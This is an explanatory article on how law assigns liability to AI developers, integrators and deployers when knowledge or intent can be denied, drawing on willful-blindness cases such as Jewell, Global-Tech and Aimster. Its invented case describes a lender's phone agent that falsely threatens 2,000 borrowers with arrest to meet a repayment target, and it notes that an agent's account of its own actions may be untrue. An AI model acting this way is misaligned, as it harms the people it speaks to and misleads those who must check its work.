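# Liability of AI developers and deployers when harmful intent can be denied

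## The chain of actors, the mental states and what makes intent deniable

AI liability is the set of legal rules that make a company or person responsible for harm done through an AI system. The consequence may be compensation after a civil lawsuit, a penalty paid to a regulator or, much more rarely, a criminal conviction. Most of the rules are older than AI and come from the law of accidents, products, fraud, employment and crime. Many depend on the defendant's state of mind, meaning whether the defendant wanted the harm, knew of it or ignored a warning.

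The required state of mind can be hard to find when AI is involved. One company trains a model, another builds software on it, a third deploys that software, and the harm happens in a conversation that no human monitors. Each company may then be able to swear truthfully that none of its staff knew what happened. If the victim has to prove knowledge, the case may fail, and lawyers disagree about how often it should.

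### Who sees what along the chain

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) traces a chain from the developer of a model, through one or more firms that adapt it, to the user and then the recipient, who encounters the result but had no part in producing it. It calls the adapting firm the deployer. In the EU's AI Act, the deployer is instead the organisation that uses the system, and someone who uses it privately is not a deployer. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI incidents and company filings, follows the Act's definitions.

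The EU sense suits questions of liability better because it picks out the company that faces the public. In that usage, the developer trains the model and releases it or sells access to it, an integrator builds a product on the model, and the deployer uses the product on customers, employees or the public. An intermediary is anyone or anything between a particular defendant and the harm, so who or what counts as one depends on the defendant. For example, a bank that uses the model is an intermediary when the developer is the defendant, and the AI agent is one when the bank is the defendant.

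Developers know their models' limitations and common failures, as Reed and colleagues point out, but not how customers will use them. Developers also control some of the most effective safeguards. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), stopping a model from generating prohibited content at the source is more reliable than making every downstream firm build its own safeguard. The paper also acknowledges that a developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting. This mattered less with older, single-purpose systems, which the developer and deployer often built together. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that both could then know or foresee the possible harms.

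The integrator writes the instructions, connects the tools and chooses the default settings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. It describes the agents that companies assemble on business platforms as the joint product of a platform that cannot foresee every use and a customer that cannot inspect the underlying model. Several of these platforms offer safety guardrails as optional modules, so the customer decides whether to use them.

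The deployer is best placed to see the harm, because it knows its customers and receives their complaints, but it often knows the least about the model. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk may stay hidden from the deployer. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. They may not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise from how several firms' components interact, and appear only once the system is running.

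The person who uses an AI agent sets the goal, while the agent selects the means and can change them along the way. Once deployed, six of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined could start a task in response to an event such as an incoming email and finish it with no human involved. But an agent is not a legal person, and as *No One to Blame* (2026) observes, nobody can sue, fine or imprison it. A court therefore has to connect the agent's act to somebody. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that an inquiry into human negligence cannot begin until someone has identified which AI acted and tied it to the person who sent it. In other cases the last actor in the chain is a human user, such as a fraudster, who intends the harm himself, and the question is whether the companies helped him.

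The victim usually sees only one conversation or decision and cannot tell whether it was an isolated error or one of thousands. The firms that provide or deploy AI systems seldom supply this information. Allmendinger and colleagues found that these firms report fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

### States of mind

American lawyers mostly take their terms for mental states from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, drafted for the states to adapt. Section 2.02 sets out four.

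A person acts with purpose when causing the result is his "conscious object". He acts with knowledge when he is aware that his conduct is "practically certain" to cause it, whether or not he wants it. Justice Elena Kagan illustrated the difference in the Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021). A driver who steers at a neighbor he hates because he wants to hit him acts purposely. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going, though he would much prefer a clear road, acts knowingly.

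Recklessness means consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk", in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Under the code, negligence involves the same kind of risk and an equally gross departure, but the person should have noticed the risk and didn't. To extend Kagan's example, a driver who sees a crowded crossing and speeds up, hoping it will clear, is reckless, while one who never sees the crossing because they are reading a text message is negligent.

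The boundary between recklessness and negligence is awareness, so an organisation can change its legal position by changing what its managers know, even if it causes the same harm. Suppose two companies run the same faulty system and injure the same number of people, but a manager at only one of them has read the warning about the fault, while the other company's copy sits in an unopened file. On their face, the definitions allow only the manager who read the warning to be found reckless. The code softens this a little by counting awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes otherwise. Many courts go further and treat willful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of a fact that one thinks highly probable, as knowledge. The distinction matters most in criminal law, because the code requires at least recklessness when a criminal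 statute does not specify a mental state.

Civil negligence is easier to prove than criminal negligence because it requires only an ordinary lapse in care. Rane (2024) explains in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the test is whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken a precaution that the defendant neglected. One of Rane's examples is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack beside his neighbor's land, was warned repeatedly that it might catch fire, and replied that he would chance it. When it caught fire, he argued that he had followed his own best judgment, but the English court refused to judge him by that standard.

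Strict liability requires no mental state, so whoever caused the harm is liable regardless of what they knew or how careful they were. In criminal law, the code mostly limits it to minor violations and to statutes whose drafters plainly intended it. In civil law, it is common for defective products, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that the EU applies it to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

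### Whose wrong it is, and how strong the proof must be

Liability is direct when it rests on the defendant's own wrongful conduct. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire. Prosecutors argued that Ford's executives had known of the design flaw and accepted the danger to save money. The jury acquitted the company.

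Secondary liability covers helping or inducing someone else's wrong, and it usually takes more to prove than direct liability. For aiding and abetting a crime, for example, prosecutors generally have to show that the helper wanted the crime to succeed. A developer whose model has millions of lawful users can nearly always deny wanting that.

Under vicarious liability, a defendant answers for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. An employer, for example, takes on an employee's whole share of the blame even if the employer was not at fault. The doctrine passes a wrong from one legal person to another, so it is difficult to apply to an AI agent, which is not a person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* sets out the policy argument for applying it to an agent that does a clerk's job: companies cannot excuse themselves by pointing to a human employee's independent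 decisions, so they should not be able to point to a machine's. In England and Wales, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose statements do not bind courts, addressed the question in July 2026. The law firm Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce sees no vicarious liability for the AI itself, though an employer may still be liable for an employee who misuses it.

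When neither the company nor the machine is a suitable defendant, blame can fall on the nearest human, though many AI agents have no human supervising them. According to Just Security, after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming device.

The standard of proof is separate from the mental state that must be proved. In an American civil case the ordinary standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), called this the default because it lets both sides share the risk of error about equally. A tougher standard, usually clear and convincing evidence, applies only where a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in rare cases of unusual government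 coercion, such as revoking someone's citizenship. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every element of the crime. A borrower who sues a lender for a knowing wrong must therefore persuade the jury that somebody there probably knew, while a prosecutor with the same evidence must prove that knowledge beyond a reasonable doubt.

The *E.M.D.* decision also matters when the defendant holds all the records. The workers in that case wanted their employer to meet the tougher standard, partly because it controlled much of the evidence. The Court refused, noting that employers have a similar advantage in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies. So without a statute, one side's control of the documents does not by itself change the standard of proof.

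### How intent becomes deniable

Intent is structurally deniable when the arrangement of work, records or contracts makes it impossible to prove that any person intended the harm or knew of it. This usually involves divided work, tests that nobody ran, records that nobody kept, a goal set without a method, and contract terms that shift responsibility to someone else. A company can end up with all five without meaning to hide anything.

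Because the work is divided, one firm knows the model's faults, another knows the instructions and a third knows the customers. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes how AI agents add a layer of autonomous decision-making that obscures the evidence linking a human instruction to the eventual act. Dividing the work is ordinary specialisation, since very few lenders or hospitals could train a language model themselves.

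A test result is evidence of what somebody knew, and a company that runs no tests produces no such evidence. It is hard to say how common this is. Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents they studied disclosed no internal safety results, but some of those companies may well have tested and kept the results private. Private results would be better for a plaintiff than no results, because she can demand existing documents in discovery, the exchange of evidence before an American trial. A company can also have innocent reasons for not testing, such as cost, or that a test of the model alone may reveal little about the finished agent.

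Deleting records is similarly deniable, and the excuse is stronger. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) stresses that a company that deploys an AI system decides what evidence to retain and how much authority to give the system. A recording of a debt-collection call may contain details of a person's income, illnesses and family troubles. Deleting it protects that person from leaks, and European data-protection law limits how long companies may keep such material, but deletion also destroys the proof of what the caller heard. The software setting is the same whether the company wanted to protect the customer's privacy or itself.

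Managers have long given sales staff a target and left the method to them. But a salesman who lies to reach his target knows that he is lying, and a lawyer can question him on the witness stand. There is no equivalent for an AI agent. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent's explanation of why it acted as it did may have no connection with the truth. Still, companies buy agents largely so that they can leave the method to the software, so the fact that a company set a goal proves very little by itself about what the company wanted.

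A supplier may use its contract with a customer to cap its liability, forbid harmful uses or obtain an indemnity, which is the customer's promise to cover its losses. Such terms can be a sensible way to put a risk on the firm best able to manage it, but they only divide the loss between the companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the person harmed has no part in that allocation. Drawing on the economics of accident law, it also warns that any firm that could reduce the harm will spend too little on prevention if it has no exposure to that harm.

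### An invented case: the lender's phone agent

Suppose a lender buys a phone agent from a software firm, which built it on a developer's model. The lender gives the agent a single goal, to raise the share of overdue loans repaid from 20% to 30%, and switches off transcript storage. In 100,000 calls, the agent threatens 2,000 people with arrest. The threats are false, because owing money on an ordinary loan is not a crime. Before release, the developer's tests had shown such threats in 3% of simulated calls when the agent had an aggressive target. The lender had received 40 complaints about the calls but had not read them.

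No one at any of the three companies told the agent to threaten people. The developer had a test result but, on the facts given, did not know about this lender or its target. The software firm sold a product with a switch for transcripts, which the lender used. Someone at the lender chose the 30% figure. The lender had received the complaints, but no individual there knew of them.

The number of calls complicates the denials. At the developer's test rate, 100,000 calls would produce about 3,000 threats. Even at one threat in 10,000 calls, the chance of making 100,000 calls with no threats would be roughly 1 in 22,000. Anyone who had both the test result and the number of calls could have been practically certain that some borrowers would hear a threat, but could not have known which ones. The facts don't show that any one person had both figures. Lawyers call knowing that some people will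 be harmed general knowledge, and knowing which people specific knowledge. Many claims depend on which of the two the victim must prove.

Who knew about the threats? Did anyone intend them, if the lender wanted the money and left the agent to find out what worked?

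## Willful blindness: when avoided knowledge counts as knowledge

Nobody at the lender read the 40 complaints, and transcript storage was switched off, so nobody could read the calls. In the ordinary sense, nobody there knew that the agent was threatening borrowers. Defendants were making this kind of argument in court long before AI. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), Justice Samuel Alito cited an 1882 New Jersey trial in which the judge told jurors that a man may not "close his eyes, when he pleases" and then excuse himself because he saw nothing. The doctrine of willful blindness, which American lawyers also call deliberate ignorance or conscious avoidance, grew from such cases.

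The usefulness of willful blindness against a company that keeps no logs depends on how strongly the defendant must have suspected a fact and what steps the defendant must have taken to avoid confirming it. Judges have argued about both requirements for fifty years.

### The hidden compartment

The leading American case began in a bar in Tijuana, where a stranger offered Charles Jewell $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. Jewell's friend turned it down because, he later testified, "It didn't sound right to me." Jewell accepted. He checked the glove box, the trunk and under the front seat, found nothing, and assumed that the border officers would find nothing either. He also noticed a void at the back of the trunk, where 110 pounds of marijuana was hidden, but left it alone.

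Federal law punished anyone who "knowingly" imported or possessed the drug, and Jewell testified that he had not known. The trial judge told the jurors that they could still convict him if his ignorance came "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction nine to four. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily claim to "know" things they are not certain of. It also worried that requiring certainty would let many couriers avoid conviction by deliberately not checking what they were carrying.

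The majority relied on the "high probability" rule in section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*. Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the Ninth Circuit, dissented because the trial judge had mentioned neither the high probability nor the code's exception for people who honestly believe otherwise. He gave the example of a child visiting Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. Even if the child decides not to find out what is inside until he gets home, he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. Kennedy also objected that the instruction let jurors convict a man they had found to be ignorant, even though the code's rule is a definition of knowledge.

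Under the code, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists is enough, regardless of what the defendant did to stay ignorant. The *Jewell* instruction instead required deliberate avoidance and didn't tell jurors how probable the fact had to seem. Most federal appeals courts went on to require both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance.

### The copied fryer

The Supreme Court adopted both requirements in a patent dispute over deep fryers. SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a fryer whose outer shell stays cool. In 1997 the American brand Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether the design infringed any patents,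 but did not tell him it had copied SEB's fryer. He missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the design.

SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing the companies that resold the fryers to infringe SEB's patent. Pentalpha answered that it had not known of the patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued Sunbeam. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that it was enough that Pentalpha had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that a patent existed. By eight votes to one, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test but upheld the verdict against Pentalpha.

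Alito's opinion sets two requirements. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists, and he must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". The Federal Circuit's test met neither requirement. A "known risk" can be small, and a manufacturer that copies any recent product runs some risk of infringing a patent. "Deliberate indifference" to the risk requires no effort to stay ignorant. Alito wanted the doctrine to require clearly more than recklessness, so that it would cover only defendants who "can almost be said to have actually known".

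Pentalpha met the stricter test because of what its chief executive, John Sham, knew and did. He held a number of American patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack American patent markings, yet he chose to copy a foreign model for sale in the United States. He also did not tell the lawyer where the design came from. Alito saw no motive for this except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". When asked whether the lawyer would have done better with that information, Sham replied only that patent searches are not easy.

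Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, dissented again. He agreed that the patent statute required knowledge but argued that willful blindness is not knowledge, because a company may think infringement quite probable and still conclude, on balance, that it is not infringing. If Congress required knowledge, he argued, judges should not add a second mental state on the ground that it is just as bad. He also objected that the Court had apparently approved the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge, in a civil case where it had not heard from criminal defense lawyers.

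He also thought the doctrine largely unnecessary. Jurors have to infer knowledge from conduct anyway, and an attempt to eliminate evidence can support that inference, so a jury might have found that Pentalpha simply knew. This argument is serious in AI cases, because the same switched-off log could be presented to a jury either as willful blindness or as circumstantial evidence of actual knowledge. But it helps a victim only if somebody did know, and in the hypothetical case of the lender, quite possibly no one did.

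### Whether the reason for staying ignorant matters

Companies nearly always have a respectable reason for not collecting information, such as cost, speed or their customers' privacy. The main dispute in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Heredia* (2007) was whether such a reason is a defense. Carmen Heredia drove her aunt's car from Nogales towards Tucson with 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, packed among dryer sheets to hide the smell. She admitted that she had noticed a detergent smell before the trip and had not believed her aunt's explanation that it came from spilled fabric softener. Her mother, a passenger, was nervous and carrying a lot of cash although she had no job. But Heredia testified that she began to suspect drugs only after the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over.

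The trial judge told the jurors that they could find that Heredia knew there were drugs in the car if she was aware of a high probability that there were and "deliberately avoided learning the truth". They could not find this if she actually believed that there were none, or was "simply careless". Heredia argued that the jury should also have had to find that her motive for staying ignorant was to have a defense if caught, as several of the court's earlier decisions had required.

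Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the majority, dropped the requirement that the defendant wanted a defense. He reasoned that a driver who doesn't check because stopping would be dangerous has not deliberately chosen to remain ignorant, so the second requirement already protects her. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, keeps the other two requirements, and according to the official comment, prosecutors need not prove that motive.

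Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed that Heredia's conviction should stand but thought that this rule would catch ordinary businesses. He noted that parcel companies such as FedEx know that some of their packages must contain drugs and choose not to open them "to save time, or money, or offense to customers". His examples fit a developer that processes millions of private conversations. Kleinfeld's version of the rule would protect a firm that honestly chose not to read them for the sake of privacy. Under the majority's version, that motive would not protect the firm, and it would have to rely on the other elements, above all the requirement that it believed wrongdoing was highly probable.

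The usual justification for the doctrine is that avoiding knowledge is as culpable as having it. In his *Global-Tech* dissent, Kennedy doubted this, asking whether a lawyer who takes care never to learn whether his client is lying is as culpable as one who puts a client on the stand knowing that he will lie. Kennedy cited the legal philosopher David Luban, whose article *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) makes the answer depend on why the person arranged not to know. Luban distinguishes the fox, who means to go ahead whatever the truth is and wants an excuse ready, from the ostrich, who would rather not face an unpleasant fact and might have stopped if forced to face it. The fox may be more culpable than someone who simply acts with knowledge, because he has also planned how to escape blame, while the ostrich is often less culpable.

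Douglas Husak and Craig Callender, whom Kennedy also cited, raised a different objection in 1994. They argued that even where a willfully ignorant person is as much to blame as a knowing one, a court that convicts him under a statute requiring knowledge is punishing him for something the legislature did not prohibit. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), Alexander Sarch defends a narrower version of the doctrine. He argues that willful ignorance is morally equivalent to knowledge when the person has seriously enough breached a duty to find out.

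Sarch's account suits companies better than the other accounts do, since it doesn't require attributing a motive to an organization. If a test costs a few hundred dollars and the system will speak to 100,000 people, skipping it is a serious breach. But jurors would have to decide how much investigation was reasonable, which is close to the question in a negligence case. Judge Susan Graber made this objection in her *Heredia* dissent, writing that the majority had created a duty to investigate "that appears nowhere in the text of the statute".

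### Ignorance built into a product

Jewell and Heredia each avoided learning one fact on one trip, but *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, involved a business that had built ignorance into its software. Aimster let people swap music files and encrypted everything they sent each other. When record companies sued its owner, John Deep, for contributing to copyright infringement, he argued that the encryption prevented him from knowing which songs his users were copying.

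Judge Richard Posner compared Deep to a drug trafficker who had pretended to be busy under the hood of his car during the delivery so that he could deny seeing it. Posner thought Deep surely had a strong suspicion that his users were infringers. Aimster's tutorial used only copyrighted music in its examples of file sharing, and its paid club, at $4.95 a month, offered the 40 songs most popular with members, all copyrighted. The decision came at an early stage of the case and settled only that the record companies were likely to win.

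Posner wrote that privacy is a social benefit and that a company offering encrypted messaging does not become liable merely because some customers use it to break the law. But Aimster produced no evidence that preventing itself from seeing the files "added important value to the service or saved significant cost", and this counted against it. It also could not show that anyone had ever used the service lawfully, and Posner blamed the encryption for that too, calling it a "self-inflicted wound". A company that destroys its records likewise loses evidence of lawful as well as unlawful use.

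English law reaches similar cases through blind-eye knowledge, named after Admiral Nelson, who is supposed to have put a telescope to his blind eye so as not to see a signal to retreat. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping v Uni-Polaris (The Star Sea)* (2001). In 1990, a fire broke out in the *Star Sea*'s engine-room workshop. The master waited about two and a half hours before using the ship's carbon dioxide system, which failed to put the fire out. Under the Marine Insurance Act 1906, insurers need not pay for a loss caused by a ship's unseaworthiness if the owners were privy to sending it to sea in that condition. The insurers argued that the owners had shut their eyes to the master's incompetence and to defective dampers, the flaps that should have helped to seal off the fire.

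In the *Star Sea* case, Lord Clyde held that blind-eye knowledge "requires a conscious reason for blinding the eye", and at least a suspicion of a truth that the person refuses to investigate. According to Casemine's summary, the insurers pointed to fires on two other ships in the fleet and to the managers' feeble response. The Lords treated that as negligence. The insurers lost because no one whose state of mind counted as the owners' had suspected either defect. A company that has had trouble with one AI system and then fails to check another is in much the same position, unless someone there actually suspected a problem with the second.

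Rosling King's *Dispute Resolution Case Law Update* (2019), a law firm's note on a later Court of Appeal decision, describes the English test as requiring a firmly grounded suspicion that particular facts may exist, followed by a conscious decision not to take any step to confirm them. "Firmly grounded" sounds a little easier to satisfy than the American "high probability". The second requirement is also easier to satisfy, because a conscious decision to do nothing is enough, whereas *Global-Tech* requires deliberate actions. An English court may still consider a weaker suspicion when deciding whether someone who helped in another person's wrong was dishonest.

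### Tests never run and logs never kept

Willful blindness is hardest to prove when nobody ran an evaluation. The plaintiff must first show that someone believed the harm highly probable, and the missing test is what would have produced that belief. The evidence must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps a complaint, a published result for the same model or a colleague's warning. Suppose an engineer at the software firm sees the developer's 3% test result and proposes repeating the test with the lender's 30% goal. Her manager cancels the test and asks her to stop putting such things in email. The plaintiff might then be able to prove both the belief and a deliberate effort to avoid confirming it. If no one at the firm ever thought of testing, the firm may have been careless, but no one there was willfully blind.

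Commissioning an evaluation does not always help the company, because it can withhold a key fact from the evaluator, as Pentalpha did. A lender might hire an outside tester to examine its phone agent without disclosing the agent's repayment goal, and then rely on the clean report. The lender would struggle to explain the omission, particularly if someone there knew that aggressive goals lead agents to make threats.

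It is less clear whether simply declining to look can ever amount to "deliberate actions". Alito criticized the Federal Circuit for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowledge, and a company that never scheduled a test will rely on that phrase. But Jewell avoided knowledge just by not checking a compartment. Alito also cited, with apparent approval, an Eighth Circuit decision that treats ignorance as deliberate when a person with clear notice of crime "intentionally failed to investigate". A conscious refusal to make an easy check therefore probably still qualifies in the United States, but merely neglecting to make one does not.

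The same distinction applies to the lender's unread complaints. A team that lets 40 letters pile up because it is short of staff has failed to look, but a supervisor who hears that several of the letters mention arrest and tells the team not to open them has acted to avoid learning what they say.

The timing of a decision to stop logging matters a great deal. If the lender switched off transcript storage when it installed the agent, before the first call, it would be difficult to prove that anyone then expected threats. Switching it off a week after a borrower had complained to a manager would look much more suspicious. Software often records who changed a setting and when, so evidence of the choice may survive even without the transcripts.

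Zero data retention is a more sympathetic case. Some developers offer it to business customers, processing the model's inputs and outputs without storing them. Hospitals, banks and law firms have obvious reasons to want this, so the developer could readily give the evidence of value that Aimster lacked. Under Kleinfeld's approach, the developer's privacy motive would defeat a charge of willful blindness. Even under the majority's approach, the developer would usually lack the necessary belief about any particular customer.

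Privacy explains only part of a developer's ignorance, however. A developer that keeps its promise not to store conversations can still read complaints from outsiders and count how often an automatic filter blocks a threatening reply, since a total reveals no private information. The privacy explanation becomes much weaker if the developer also gives up these sources of information, or if it suggests zero retention to a customer just after receiving credible reports of abuse.

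### Which fact must be highly probable

In the leading cases, the defendant avoided learning a single existing fact, such as whether the fryer was patented or whether there were drugs in the car. With an AI system that misbehaves some of the time, several facts could be the one avoided, and their probabilities differ widely.

If the developer's test result is accurate, the chance of a threat on any one call is 3%, which nobody would describe as high. The chance of at least one threat passes 50% at the 23rd call and reaches about 95% by the 100th (1 − 0.97^100).

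Someone who knew the test rate and the number of calls would therefore have general knowledge, but would fall well short of specific knowledge about Mrs. Jones, because her one call is unlikely to include a threat. If the lender called her ten times, her chance of hearing at least one threat would rise to about 26%, which is still not high in any ordinary sense.

These figures hold only if every call has the same independent chance of a threat, which is unlikely with a real agent. It might, for example, threaten only borrowers who mention that they have lost their job. If those borrowers make up 5% of calls and receive all the threats, each has a 60% chance of being threatened. Anyone who knew of that pattern would come much closer to knowing who the victims would be. Companies can find such patterns by breaking down their results, but a company that reports only the average may never find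 them.

The standard for knowledge also depends on timing. Section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code* sets a lower standard for facts that already exist, while knowledge of a future result requires practical certainty. Before the agent makes its first call, the threats are future results, and a 95% chance might not be enough. After 100 calls, there is a 95% probability that the agent has already threatened someone, and the lower standard applies because this is now a question of existing fact. The agent's tendency to make threats exists from the start, and the developer had measured it. A plaintiff will therefore prefer to define the fact as the tendency, while a defendant will insist on the individual call.

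Courts allow some vagueness about what the defendant knew. The Ninth Circuit judges in *Jewell* agreed unanimously that a courier need not know which illegal drug he is carrying, as long as he knows he is carrying one. He must know this about his own car, and knowing that some cars crossing the border that day contained drugs would not be enough. Kleinfeld drew the same distinction for parcels. FedEx can be sure that drugs are somewhere in its network without "knowingly" carrying them in any particular package.

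In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons considers a firm that builds so many skyscrapers that it can predict some workers will die. Few people would call the firm a knowing killer, and Simons argues that such statistical knowledge is ordinarily much less culpable than knowing that one's act will harm an individual. Otherwise a careful builder would become a knowing killer merely by growing large enough, while a reckless builder of a single tower would not. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of accident law, similarly limits when substantial certainty of harm counts as intent. The harm must be to a particular victim or to someone in a small class of potential victims in a localized area. A class of 100,000 borrowers across a country would be too large, but forty nursing home residents who all use the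 same medication chatbot might be a small enough class.

The comparison with construction is too favorable to the lender. Building work has risks that remain after every reasonable precaution, and society accepts them for the sake of the buildings. Falsely threatening people with arrest has no benefit, and a company that knows how often it happens can often reduce the rate by changing an instruction. That is a good argument for liability, but mostly for liability based on recklessness or negligence, where a known rate of harm is powerful evidence. Where a rule requires knowledge about a particular victim, a high rate across all customers doesn't prove that knowledge.

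### Knowledge without purpose

Even specific knowledge may not establish liability when the law requires purpose. Willful blindness can stand in for knowledge because a person who is nearly sure of a fact is close to knowing it, but being nearly sure that harm will occur does not bring a person closer to wanting it. The doctrine therefore satisfied the inducement rule in *Global-Tech*, which required knowledge, but it is much less useful to a prosecutor who has to prove purpose.

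In *Aimster*, Posner contrasted a shop that sells slinky dresses with a massage parlor that sells only sex. The shop's owner does not aid prostitution even if he knows which of his customers are prostitutes, because his contribution to the crime is slight and the threat of prosecution would burden a lawful trade. The parlor's owner, who knows what his staff sell, is guilty because the crime is his business. The Supreme Court has since moved copyright law closer to the dress-shop rule, holding in *Cox v. Sony* (2026) that supplying a service while knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough to make the supplier liable.

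The prosecution of FedEx shows how hard the remaining step can be. Just Security recounts that federal prosecutors indicted the company in 2014 for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. They alleged that drug enforcement officials, the Food and Drug Administration and Congress had all warned FedEx, and that it kept shipping even after some pharmacy owners were arrested and convicted. If those allegations were true, prosecutors didn't need to show willful blindness, since FedEx had been told about specific customers. UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million. But the judge reportedly doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx knew the drugs were illegal and intended their illegal distribution, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. They gave no reason, so the outcome has no force as precedent.

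The developer of the lender's model would be in a stronger position than FedEx, since it sells the same access to everyone and had no warning about this customer. A jury might decide that the developer deliberately avoided learning about the threats, but that would not show that anyone there wanted them to succeed, as a charge of aiding and abetting requires.

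## Inferring intent from design, instructions and records

People rarely admit that they wanted a crime to succeed, so courts infer intent from what they did, wrote, built and earned. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) quotes the English trial judge in *R v Moloney*, who told jurors that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and see what he intended. Investigators can open software and read its instructions and settings, but liability depends on what the people behind it intended, and they may have written down only a lawful goal.

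### What foresight proves

English courts have argued for decades about when foreseeing a result amounts to intending it. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. Murder requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury, and prosecutors did not claim that Woollin wanted either. The trial judge told jurors they could still find intention if Woollin had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter, because ignoring a substantial risk is recklessness. Under the direction that Ashton sets out, jurors may find intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was "a virtual certainty" and that the defendant appreciated this.

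Lawyers still disagree about whether foreseeing that a result is virtually certain amounts to intending it or is only evidence from which jurors may find intent. The Court of Appeal preferred the second view in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), but saw little practical difference between the two.

In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that when someone is accused of helping another person commit a crime, foresight of the crime is evidence of intent to help, sometimes strong evidence, which the jury must weigh with everything else. Ameen Jogee had encouraged a friend who then stabbed a man to death. Since the 1980s, courts had convicted people in his position of murder if they foresaw that a companion might kill. The Supreme Court held that those courts had been wrong to equate foresight with intent to help. If an AI developer foresees that some of its million customers will commit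 fraud, jurors can consider that foresight, but it is very weak evidence that the developer meant to help any of them.

Ashton also explains that a person can intend a side effect that he knows will follow if he achieves his main purpose, like the bomber who destroys an aircraft for the insurance money and knows that the passengers will die. But he does not intend a result that he is acting to avoid, like the father who throws his child from a burning house to save its life and knows that the fall will injure it. By the same reasoning, a company that knows about threats has a good answer to a charge of intending them if it installs a filter, even if it knows that a few will get through, but not if it installs nothing.

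American courts also examine the defendant's own beliefs, even when an outsider would find the defendant's position reasonable. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), whistleblowers sued two pharmacy chains under the False Claims Act, which penalizes people who knowingly overcharge the government. The chains had to report their "usual and customary" prices to the public health programs Medicare and Medicaid. According to the whistleblowers, Safeway sold one drug to nearly all its cash customers for $10 while reporting a price above $80. The lower courts ruled for the chains because "usual and customary" was vague enough that a reasonable pharmacy might have read it as the chains did.

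The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Act defines knowledge as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that all three depend on what the defendant believed when submitting the claim. The whistleblowers had evidence that the chains thought their discounted prices were the usual ones and tried to hide those prices. If so, a reasonable interpretation their lawyers thought of later would not help them.

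When a hospital lets an AI system choose the billing codes on its Medicare claims, nobody there has a belief about most individual claims, so the evidence would concern what managers believed about the system. If the billing director had written in an email that the software kept picking codes for costlier treatment than patients received, the email would be evidence against the hospital even if its lawyers could later defend every code.

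### Warnings, tailored help and profit

Warnings are the most common evidence of awareness. In *People v. Knoller*, a California case recounted in Just Security, two large dogs killed a neighbor in the hallway of an apartment building. People had repeatedly warned Marjorie Knoller about the dogs, which had been out of control or threatened someone about 30 times. She admitted she wasn't strong enough to hold them, but she kept walking them without muzzles. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the California Supreme Court held that the charge required her to be aware that she was endangering someone's life, but not that death was highly probable.

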